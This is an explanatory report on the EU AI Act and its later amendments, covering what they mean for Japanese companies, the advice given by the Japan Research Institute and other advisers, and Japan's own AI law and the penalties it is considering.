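# The Japan Research Institute on the EU AI Act and its implications for Japanese firms

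## The Japan Research Institute and the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024

The Japan Research Institute, Limited (JRI; 日本総合研究所, usually shortened to 日本総研) is a Japanese think tank, consultancy and IT company in the SMBC Group, the financial group around Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation. The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it also binds companies outside Europe, Japanese manufacturers, banks and software firms have had to work out which parts apply to them, and consultancies such as JRI are paid to advise on such questions.

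JRI started out in computing. SMFG's *日本総合研究所 沿革系統図*, a corporate family tree from the group's holding company, Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, begins with a section of Sumitomo Bank and the information-services firm that followed it in February 1969. The firm took the JRI name in 1989, and SMFG has owned it outright since 2003. According to the Japan Research Institute's *What’s JRI* (2026), a set of recruiting slides, it had 5,312 employees at the end of March 2026 and sales of 299.4 billion yen in the year to March 2025. In October 2025 SMFG, in *日本総研ホールディングスのグループ内再編について* (2025), announced a merger of JRI with its immediate parent company and a sister firm, Nikko System Solutions, to strengthen the group's IT development. (日本総研 is easy to confuse with 大和総研, the Daiwa Institute of Research, a separate company that has also published on the Act.)

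AI regulation concerns both the policy researchers at the Japan Research Institute (JRI) and its Advanced Technology Lab (先端技術ラボ). SMBC Group's *The JRI Future Vol. 1* divides JRI's work into think tank, consulting and IT solutions. According to the Japan Research Institute's *Message for Candidates*, the think tank studies domestic and overseas economies and makes policy proposals, while the consultants advise on management strategy. *日本総研 先端技術ラボにおけるAI分野の技術リサーチと応用事例等 ご紹介* (2025), a JRI conference presentation, describes the lab as the SMBC Group's research and development body for AI and similar fields. The lab surveys and tests new technology, publishes reports and looks for uses in the group's businesses; its leaflet, the Japan Research Institute's *先端技術ラボ* (2026), promises a neutral choice of topics, free of ties to particular products.

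JRI also has a financial interest in the Act, because it sells advice and a demanding law increases demand for advice. It builds systems for the kind of firm the Act addresses. Its sister companies lend to consumers and issue credit cards, and the Act applies its strictest rules for permitted uses to scoring people's creditworthiness. These interests are worth remembering when a consultancy urges companies to prepare early, though they do not make JRI's analysis wrong.

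### Four levels of risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has 113 articles and 13 annexes. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, calls it "a product safety legislation at heart". It treats AI systems like toys or machines, which the maker must make safe before selling. She writes that the EU adopted it because existing law left gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and because the EU feared that its 27 member states would each write their own AI rules and split the single market. Whether software counts as an "AI system" depends on whether it infers from its input how to produce an output. NLI Research Institute (2024), another Japanese institute, treats this as the key to the definition.

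Japanese summaries usually present the Act as four ascending levels of risk. Examples include 矢田's *EU AI 規則（AI Act）公布* (2024), a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research, and 欧州連合日本政府代表部's *EU AI規則の概要* (2024), an overview from Japan's mission to the EU. The levels are a way of explaining the Act, which itself has a list of banned practices, a class of high-risk systems and an article on transparency. A single product can fall under more than one of these. For example, a recruitment tool that talks to applicants through a chatbot has to meet both the high-risk and the transparency rules.

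The AI Act bans AI practices that pose an unacceptable risk. For example, a Japanese retailer with shops in Germany may not use cameras and software to infer its cashiers' moods. The European Commission (2025) uses emotion detection at work as its example of a prohibited practice, and Article 5 allows it only for medical or safety purposes. The article also prohibits harmful manipulation, certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

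The Act allows high-risk systems on certain conditions, and a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. If a Japanese endoscope maker adds software that flags suspicious tissue, for example, the software is likely to be high-risk. Cars are listed in the same annex as these products, but Article 2(2) leaves AI in vehicles mostly to the EU's separate vehicle rules, an important exception for Japanese carmakers. The second applies to sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A program that ranks job applicants is the clearest business example. Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but providers can't use this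 argument for systems that profile people, as applicant-ranking programs do.

Limited-risk AI systems are subject to disclosure rules. A hotel chain's booking chatbot, for example, must make clear to guests that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial.

Any other use of AI, such as a wholesaler's demand forecast, carries minimal risk and no product requirements. Article 4 of the Act as adopted still required all providers and deployers, including those in this category, to take measures so that their staff understood AI well enough for the job.

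### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do

Suppose a software company in Osaka sells applicant-ranking software to employers in France. The Osaka company is the *provider*, which develops the system and markets it under its own name. The employers are *deployers*, which use it in their professional activity. Most of the burden falls on Osaka, which must:

- run a risk-management process for the whole life of the system;
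- use training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible;
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- build in automatic logging;
- give deployers usable instructions, including the system's known limits;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it and override it;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- operate a quality-management system;
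- pass a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database;
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities.

Providers of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside inspector. Smuha notes that a provider that follows harmonised European standards is presumed to comply, although the standards bodies were still writing those standards when the Act passed.

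The French employers have fewer duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure that their input data suit its purpose, keep the logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. They must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system in the workplace, and tell applicants that it is used in decisions about them. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This last duty would apply to a lender in JRI's own group if it scored borrowers in the EU.

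Under Article 25, a deployer or distributor becomes the provider, and takes on a long list of duties, if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A trading house that rebrands a supplier's high-risk software for its European customers could therefore take on all of these duties, though Article 25 lets the two companies divide them by contract if only the brand changes.

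### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Commission's 2021 draft did not cover them, and Smuha attributes the addition to the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

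The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. The Commission counts loss of control over a model among the systemic risks.

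It was less clear which companies count as providers. The Commission addressed this in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. Under the guidelines' working test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but they will guide enforcement, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

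A company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it trains with more than a third of the compute used for the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as applying in "exceptional circumstances". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) treats the one-third threshold as a presumption within a case-by-case judgement, which leaves slightly more room for dispute.

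Numbers show how high the bar is. Take a Japanese insurer that downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A standard estimate allows six operations per parameter per token:

- original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations;
- one third of that: 2.1 × 10^24;
- the insurer's fine-tuning on 2 billion tokens of claims files: 6 × 70 billion × 2 billion = 8.4 × 10^20.

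The insurer has used about 0.013% of the original compute and would need 2,500 times the amount it has used to reach the threshold. Since the parameter count is the same in both cases, the comparison depends only on the amount of training text, and the insurer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens.

If a company can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. The claims-file project stays well below even the smaller threshold. But if the insurer also trained the model on 400 billion tokens of Japanese text, it would use about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, which is under 3% of the original compute but five times the fixed threshold for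 ordinary models. A company planning work on that scale should first ask the developer for the compute figure.

A company that crosses the compute threshold becomes a provider, but its duties cover only its own modification, which limits the burden. A company that stays below the threshold is still subject to the rules on AI systems. If the insurer uses its fine-tuned model to price life insurance for customers in the EU, for example, it is responsible for a high-risk system no matter how little compute it used. A company can also become a model's provider by building the model into a product for the EU market when the developer released it outside Europe and expressly excluded EU use.

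Most Japanese companies will never train a large model. 石川 (2025) warned in *EU AI法*, a newsletter of the Tokyo law firm Nishimura & Asahi, that the duties for high-risk systems apply to considerably more of them than the duties for models do.

### How the Act reaches companies in Japan

Article 2 sets the scope, and three of its clauses do most of the work for Japanese firms.

A camera maker in Nagoya that sells an AI inspection device to factories in Poland falls under Article 2(1)(a), which covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It may have few obligations under the Act, because a device that looks for scratches on sheet metal is probably minimal-risk. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*, tells foreign suppliers that they must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. However, the Act requires this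 only of providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so the camera maker probably does not need one.

If a Japanese trading company's subsidiary in Düsseldorf licenses American software to screen job applicants, Article 2(1)(b) covers the subsidiary because it is a deployer located in the EU. The parent has no duties merely as a shareholder. But if the parent wrote the software and supplied it under the parent's own name to the subsidiary, the parent would be the provider, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system for first use in the EU, even without a sale.

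The hardest case is an AI system that is neither hosted nor sold in Europe. For example, a company's Tokyo headquarters might run a system in Japan that ranks staff for promotion, and its managers in Milan might act on the ranking. Article 2(1)(c), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers providers and deployers in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The headquarters is therefore subject to the Act, and its system is high-risk.

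The scope of that clause is debatable. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope Part 2* (2024) points out that the recital (the explanatory preamble) refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article has only "is used". If a Tokyo research firm sends an AI-generated credit assessment to a client in Osaka, and the client forwards it to Paris without asking, the firm is probably outside the Act under the recital's wording but may be inside it under the article's. Bird & Bird's guide adopts the "intended" wording. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override an article, though it uses recitals to interpret unclear articles. Until a court rules, the cautious course is to plan for the article as written and to limit by contract where clients may send the output.

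### The original timetable and the fines

The duties were to start in stages, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* sets out by chapter.

| Date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices; staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose model duties; supervisory bodies; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit, and transparency |
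| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in products that need an outside safety check |

These are the dates as adopted; the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later postponed the high-risk ones. The staggered dates left gaps in enforcement. The bans took effect six months before the penalty chapter, and the Commission could fine model providers only from August 2026, a year after their duties began. Products already on sale were treated more leniently, except under the bans. The European Commission explained that, under the original dates, a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2026 would come under the Act only after a significant modification (systems for public authorities had a separate deadline), and that models released before 2 August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

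The Act caps fines at a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher cap applies. The caps are 35 million euros or 7% of turnover for banned practices, and 15 million euros or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, transparency and general-purpose models. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover.

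A company with worldwide turnover of 10 billion euros therefore faces a fine of at most 700 million euros for a banned practice, 300 million for breaching its duties on high-risk systems and 100 million for misleading a regulator. Because the ceilings are based on worldwide turnover, a Japanese group with 2% of its sales in Europe could in theory owe more than three years of European revenue for a single banned practice. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional. Small and medium-sized firms are subject to the lower of the two ceilings, so a start-up with 10 million euros of turnover faces at most 700,000 euros for a banned practice rather than 35 million.

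## Explanations and advice to Japanese firms before Japan had an AI law, 2021 to May 2025

Japanese firms could read about the EU AI Act for four years before Japan's parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025. Searches found no JRI report or column on the Act from those years, though JRI may well have published some. This section therefore describes advice from the business federation Keidanren, law firms, public bodies and other research institutes.

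### Keidanren's objections to the 2021 draft

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, replied on 6 August with *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見* (2021). Keidanren endorsed the goal of trustworthy AI but mainly objected that the draft left too much room for interpretation about which systems were banned or high-risk. It warned that this could discourage investment in Europe and hold back young AI firms. It asked the EU to clarify the definitions or issue guidelines before the law applied, and to keep new rules to the necessary minimum.

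The English version, Keidanren's *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act*, singles out the phrase "publicly accessible spaces", which described the places where the draft restricted police use of live facial recognition. A Japanese company selling cameras to a European police force would want to know whether a station concourse or a factory gate counts. The preamble of the adopted Act mostly resolves this by naming shops, banks and railway stations as public and leaving out factories and offices that only staff may enter.

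Keidanren had a point about the timing of guidelines. The Commission published its guidance on banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and the Act gave it until February 2026 to explain the high-risk categories. Anyone advising a Japanese company in 2024 was therefore classifying its systems while the boundaries of the categories were still unclear.

Keidanren also questioned whether the high-risk duties were worth their cost, citing the Commission's impact assessment. The Commission estimated that for an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, compliance would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros and verification another 3,000 to 7,500 euros, or together roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The burden could be heavier for a small supplier, which might also have to set up a quality-management system and recover the cost from only a few sales.

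The EU did not adopt Keidanren's requests that companies from outside the EU have a say through the planned European AI Board and international standards bodies. Under the adopted Act, the Board consists of representatives of the member states and industry sits in a separate advisory forum. The Commission asked European bodies to write the supporting standards. Keidanren had more success with its argument that the law should not burden providers alone. The draft already placed some duties on users, and the final text added more. It also required suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to help the provider comply.

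### Japan's voluntary guidelines

知財ぷりずむ's *知財法務の勘所Ｑ＆Ａ（第52回）* (2021), a legal column from the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, reported that Japan had put off a general AI law as unsuited to domestic circumstances. The economy ministry had instead issued voluntary governance guidelines in July 2021. The column also explained that the EU's AI Act would be a regulation, not a directive, so it would bind companies directly without waiting for each member state to write its own version.

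On 19 April 2024 the economy ministry and the internal affairs ministry merged those guidelines with two older sets to produce the AI Guidelines for Business, which 矢田, the Daiwa Institute of Research analyst, described in *AI 事業者ガイドラインの公表* (2024). The guidelines carry no fines and address companies that develop AI, provide it or use it in their business. They recommend more effort where the risk is greater, and call on companies to set up AI governance (internal rules and responsibilities for managing AI) and keep improving it.

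*EU AI Act の概要* (2024), by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, compares the guidelines with the Act. The guidelines list seven things for every company to attend to: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The seven principles behind the Act are mostly the same, but they include security under technical robustness and add social and environmental well-being.

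The resemblance can mislead, because the EU's seven principles appear only in the Act's preamble and are not binding. The Act's enforceable duties are in its articles and are far more specific. A recruitment-software company that has checked its product for bias, as the Japanese guidelines recommend, has made a useful start on the Act's data requirements. It still needs a technical file, a declaration of conformity and a CE mark, and following the guidelines does not create a presumption that it complies with EU law.

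The Japanese guidelines and the Act also use the word *provider* differently, which can mislead firms. In the guidelines, a *developer* builds an AI system and a *provider* (提供者) offers it to others as part of a product or service. The Act calls a company that does either a *provider*, as long as it supplies the system under its own name. A software company that calls itself a developer in its Japanese compliance documents may find no such role in the Act and wrongly conclude that the heaviest duties fall on someone else.

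### The argument over binding rules

NLI Research Institute assessed the guidelines in December 2024, using the EU law as a reference. The official reason for them, it says, is that AI poses large risks to society in some fields, and the resulting friction could hold back its use. Good governance is therefore meant to help AI spread. The first part of the institute's series on the Act notes that the law's stated purposes also include promoting the uptake of AI. Japan and the EU disagreed mainly about whether companies would manage the risks without the threat of a fine.

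The AI Strategic Council, which advises the Japanese government, drafted its *Interim Report* with a government study group at the end of 2024. The report favoured guidelines by default and binding rules only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. Existing laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, would continue to apply. This arrangement is faster, since ministries can revise guidelines in months, while the EU took more than three years to pass its Act.

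Japanese officials also thought it was too early to copy anyone else's rules. In *AI規制について*, a talk on 22 July 2024, 平本健二, deputy head of the Japan AI Safety Institute, said that people often assumed detailed regulation was well advanced, when countries were still working out what to do. His institute advises the government and is not a regulator. It had 25 or 26 staff at the time, against about 60 at the EU's AI Office. He was right that much of the detail was missing, but the EU had published the final text of the Act ten days earlier, and a company selling hiring software in France had to prepare to comply with it.

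The legal scholar 新保史生 of Keio University argued against relying on voluntary rules in *AI規正論* (2023). The title replaces the usual word for regulation with a homophone that means putting something right. He objected to endless trial and error with guidelines, but he knew that Japanese companies disliked outright prohibitions. He therefore proposed a law that would let companies choose how to comply, while technical standards worked as de facto requirements at the point of sale. A new commission would oversee the scheme, which would centre on a Japanese system of conformity assessment. This is fairly close to the EU's product-safety model, and it would have given exporters a domestic process to build on. It would also have imposed some of the costs that worried Keidanren on companies that never sell abroad.

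*Cabinet Resignation Triggered by a System Glitch*, a column from RIETI, a Japanese government-affiliated economic research institute, describes the kind of harm that binding rules are meant to prevent. Dutch authorities relied on a fraud-detection system to demand childcare benefits back from more than 10,000 households. The system made no allowance for paperwork errors, and officials singled out people of particular races or with more than one nationality. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The case shows how much damage automated decisions can do before anyone stops them. Voluntary guidelines would probably not have helped much, but the Netherlands already had binding data-protection law, and that did not prevent the scandal either.

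小川亮, a legal scholar at Kokugakuin University, interviewed Japanese companies and surveyed citizens for a November 2024 University of Tokyo working paper. Both groups widely accepted that rules should be stricter where risks are greater. The Act and the Japanese guidelines both claim to follow that principle, so supporters of either could cite the result.

Japan's choice had a limited effect on exporters. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies find it cheaper to apply them everywhere than to make separate products. A University of Tokyo webinar on 11 December 2024, recorded in Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect* (2024), covered how Japanese companies should prepare for it. The speakers included Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute, and Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University. The organisers returned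 to the question in the fourth event of the series, Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect* (2025), two weeks before Japan passed its own law. An institute set up by the Japanese government supported the series, which suggests that a purely domestic approach had limits.

### How well the advisers explained the Act

The advisers agreed that the Act sorts AI by risk and can apply to companies in Japan, but they differed over how many companies needed to be concerned. PwC Legal Japan wrote in July 2024 that Japanese companies could not ignore the Act. *EU AI法(EU AI Act)の概要と特徴の解説* (2025), from the security-software vendor Trend Micro, said more cautiously that it concerned some of them. Trend Micro's wording is the better guide, since a company with no customers, staff or users of its output in the EU does not need to do anything under the Act.

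ARC WATCHING's *AI規則で先行するEU、日米の動きは* (2024), from the research centre of the chemicals group Asahi Kasei, pointed out that a company may come under the Act even if it never deals with Europe, because the AI it developed may reach the EU through someone else. This matters a lot in Japan, where many manufacturers sell to other manufacturers. The article also said that the bans would apply from December 2024, which was two months too early but harmless to anyone who relied on it.

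A simplification in 矢田's August 2024 report on the Act could have done more harm. She places minimal-risk AI outside the regulation, apart from voluntary codes of conduct, as most summaries do. That is true of the product requirements, but the staff-literacy duty applied even to these systems. A company whose German office used only demand forecasts and a spam filter could have read her summary and missed that duty.

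NLI Research Institute's four-part series, published between 16 October and 6 November 2024, covered the law in more depth than the shorter guides. One part covered high-risk systems, and another covered conformity assessment, transparency and general-purpose models. Like those guides, the series simplified in places. The final part compared an AI system to the human brain, which the legal definition does not mention. A bank that scores borrowers in Spain using a decision tree trained on old loan files should assume that the Act applies, even though a decision tree does not resemble a brain.

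### One company's preparations

Suppose that in spring 2025 a machine-tool maker in Hiroshima, with a sales subsidiary in Munich, decides to follow this advice.

The first step in PwC Legal Japan's July 2024 newsletter on preparing for the EU AI Act is to identify the company's AI systems and general-purpose models. For example, an IT department in Hiroshima might know of three systems and learn of a fourth, a program that ranks job applicants, only when someone asks the Munich office what it has bought.

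Next, the company works out its role for each system. 矢田 describes the roles in the Japanese guidelines, but the company also needs to know its role under the Act, since the two sets of roles sometimes differ. It can then place each system on the four-level scale that 矢田 and others describe.

| AI system | Role under the Japanese guidelines | Role under the Act | Treatment under the Act as adopted |
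|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased inspection cameras, used only in the Hiroshima plant | User | None | Outside the Act |
| Software that predicts tool wear, developed in-house and sold with machines in the EU | Developer and provider | Provider | Probably minimal risk |
| Chatbot built to order for the European website | Provider | Provider | Disclosure to users |
| American program that ranks applicants in Munich | User | Deployer (the subsidiary) | High-risk |

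If the wear software only tells the customer when to change a drill bit, it is probably minimal-risk. If it also stops the machine to protect the operator, it may be a safety component, and the company could face the full set of high-risk duties as its provider. An engineer has to check which it does, because a lawyer reading the product brochure may not know what the software controls.

The company then names a person in charge, as the guidelines' accountability principle calls for. One manager in Hiroshima can keep the list up to date, but under the Act's oversight rule the applicant-ranking program needs someone in Munich who understands its results and has the authority to overrule them. That person first checks whether the program infers emotions from video interviews, because the ban on this was already in force. The only other duty that applied to the company by then was staff training.

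The same accountability principle covers records. For the wear software, the company writes, signs and dates a page explaining why it does not consider the product high-risk. The Act does not require this for an ordinary minimal-risk product, but the page will prevent a lot of argument if a customer asks about the classification in 2027 or an engineer later adds an emergency stop. For the applicant-ranking program, the Munich office makes sure that it can obtain the logs it will have to keep, which may be stored on the vendor's servers in the United States.

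The guidelines recommend that companies settle by contract who is responsible for what. In February 2025 the economy ministry published a checklist for AI contracts, which covers what a supplier may do with the data a customer enters. The Munich office should also ask the American vendor to commit to a conformity assessment before the high-risk rules apply and, if the vendor refuses, negotiate a right to end the contract. Sales contracts need the same attention, for the reason the Asahi Kasei researchers gave. If the Hiroshima company licenses its wear software to a robot maker in Nagoya and the robots end up in a Czech factory, the contract should specify whose name goes on the software and who must answer to European regulators.

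## Changes in EU and Japanese law and in the advice to firms, May 2025 to December 2026

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first law specifically on AI, on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The law mainly aims to increase the development and use of AI. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a set of slides on the law, begins with the concerns that Japan lags behind in AI and that many of its citizens feel uneasy about the technology. In response, the government chose to promote AI while relying mostly on existing laws to deal with its harms.

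The Act requires very little of companies. Of its 28 articles, only Article 7 really addresses business, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Under that article, companies that use AI in their products or operations should try to make good use of it, and they must cooperate with government measures.

If a recruitment app in Osaka ranked women below equally qualified men, Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act would let the government gather information, analyse the case and give the company guidance or advice. If the company ignored the government, it could not be fined under the Act, though Japan's separate ban on sex discrimination in recruitment would still apply. The Act does not mention foreign companies, but according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, discussions in parliament made clear that it should cover them too.

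On 19 December 2025, Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, adopted a guideline under Article 13, and on 23 December the cabinet approved an AI Basic Plan. The English factsheet from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) translates the guideline's aim as ensuring the "appropriateness" of AI development and use, which roughly means developing and using AI responsibly. The plan's principles are to promote innovation and manage risk together, to respond quickly to change, and to treat domestic and foreign policy as one. In *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流* (2026), 津田 and 藤井, lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, describe the law, the guideline and the plan as the three pillars of Japan's AI strategy.

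One Asia warns companies that the lack of penalties does not mean they can do nothing. It sees the December guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026, as filling the gaps in the law. The warning seems prudent. Neither document is binding, but a lender whose chatbot gave a customer ruinous advice would find it awkward to explain why it had ignored both.

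### What the EU postponed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start only once the supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need an outside safety check. The Commission said the delay was needed because the standards were late. The Asahi Kasei paper *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026) describes it as a concession to big technology companies and the US government, which had complained that strict rules would hold back innovation. Both explanations are plausible, and companies did need the standards, because without them a provider has to work out for itself what "suitable" accuracy means.

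Parliament and the Council kept the two dates but dropped the link to standards. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the high-risk duties for hiring and credit would have begun. So for eight months, Japanese companies had to prepare for a deadline that the EU would probably move but hadn't yet.

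Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU changes the law a second time.

These are the dates that now matter most:

| Date | What applies | A product it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; machine-readable marking by generative systems put on the market from this date | A hotel chain's booking chatbot |
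| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems already on the market; two new bans | An image generator launched in 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | Software that ranks job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that need an outside safety check | An endoscope that flags suspicious tissue |

The February 2025 bans and the duties for general-purpose models remain in force, and the Commission can now fine model providers.

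Companies that heard only that Brussels had "delayed the AI Act" could easily miss the first two rows. Generated content must carry marks that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The Commission had originally proposed giving the older systems until February 2027, so a Tokyo company that planned around the proposal without reading the final text would already be late.

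The new bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes that the bans apply to selling such systems as well as using them. A phone app that undresses people in photographs is an obvious target. A general image editor that can be used the same way is a harder case, and its developer should test whether users can do this before offering it in Europe.

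Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists several smaller changes. One widens the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. This could help makers of applicant-ranking software, who can hardly check whether it disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to that minority. Another gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The Commission also proposed replacing companies' duty on staff AI literacy with a duty on governments to encourage training, so a company using a 2024 checklist should compare its Article 4 entry with the amended text.

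The delay gives the Hiroshima machine-tool maker until December 2027 to bring the program that ranks applicants in Munich into compliance, but its website chatbot has had to identify itself as a machine since August 2026. If the chatbot composes its own replies, the marking rule probably applies as well. The wear software needs to be reassessed if it can stop a machine to protect the operator, because the Omnibus also amends the EU's machinery regulation, which starts to apply in January 2027. An engineer and a lawyer should read the two laws together.

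### Japan moves towards penalties

While the EU was loosening its timetable, Japan began to consider binding rules. The second AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, promised to keep actively reviewing the system, including the AI Promotion Act. On 22 October the Yomiuri newspaper reported that the government was considering fines for companies that neglected to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks or defied investigations and orders. 정승필 relayed the report for the Korean outlet iNews24 in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026). The same reform programme also aimed to relax the rules that stop AI from doing some of the work of lawyers and tax accountants.

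A Cabinet Office working group began working out the details six days later. Its draft of 11 November, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), proposed a duty on companies with highly capable AI to keep it safe, reports to the government, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. The outline of 18 November added a larger role for the AI Safety Institute. It also split reporting into two duties, under which companies would have to report serious harm on their own initiative and answer government requests for information.

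One reason the working group gave for wanting stronger powers was that some companies had refused to cooperate when the government investigated under Article 16. The outline does not name the companies. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) also reports that the group cited growing concern in 2026 about cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI behaving unexpectedly.

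The outline rejects fines for developing or using AI badly and proposes what it calls "indirect" penalties. A developer that releases a model without adequate protection against its use in hacking breaches the safety duty but is not fined for that alone. The government first asks for information or recommends a fix, and the developer risks punishment only if it refuses. This is milder than one option the Yomiuri reported in October, which would have penalised the neglect itself. The outline is also unclear about whether a company can be penalised for ignoring a recommendation. One passage says it can, but the list of provisions that carry penalties mentions only reporting duties and orders.

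Under the EU Act, by contrast, a breach of the duty is enough for a fine. The difference matters most when the harm is sudden. A Japanese regulator could not punish a developer whose carelessness enabled an attack last week if the developer now answers every question and follows every instruction. The indirect approach has one advantage, which is that a developer that discovers a flaw has less reason to hide it.

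The rules would cover few companies. The working group thought it inappropriate to deal with all AI risks in one law, and limited the duties to AI capable of playing a central part in serious harm, but did not say how to measure that capability. It is also considering an exemption for specialised services that pose little risk. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25 training operations, and the American state laws in the group's comparison apply from 10^26. Japan's capability test could in principle cover a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking. Such a test is less predictable, because a developer can count operations before training begins but may not know what a model can do until afterwards.

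The rules would cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model developer, had argued for this at the 11 November meeting, saying that rules that left out foreign providers would burden only domestic ones. The outline is more lenient towards companies that build someone else's model into their own service. The group is wary of imposing the safety duty on them if the model's developer has already met it. A Japanese bank that runs its customer chatbot on an American model would probably have no new obligations.

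Two American developers at the same meeting disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also asked that one evaluation and one report satisfy the requirements of several countries. Google opposed any duties that apply before release and wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as serious harm that had occurred in Japan. Google's proposal would be cheaper for firms to follow, but the government would learn that a model was dangerous only after it had caused harm.

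*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported on 27 November that a government AI strategy panel had outlined a bill to amend the Act, and that the government hoped to finalise the bill early and submit it to parliament. Jiji thought the bill's duty to prevent cyberattacks was aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo News report, also describes compulsory safety measures, reports of serious incidents and new penalties. The existing law continues to apply until parliament passes the amendment.

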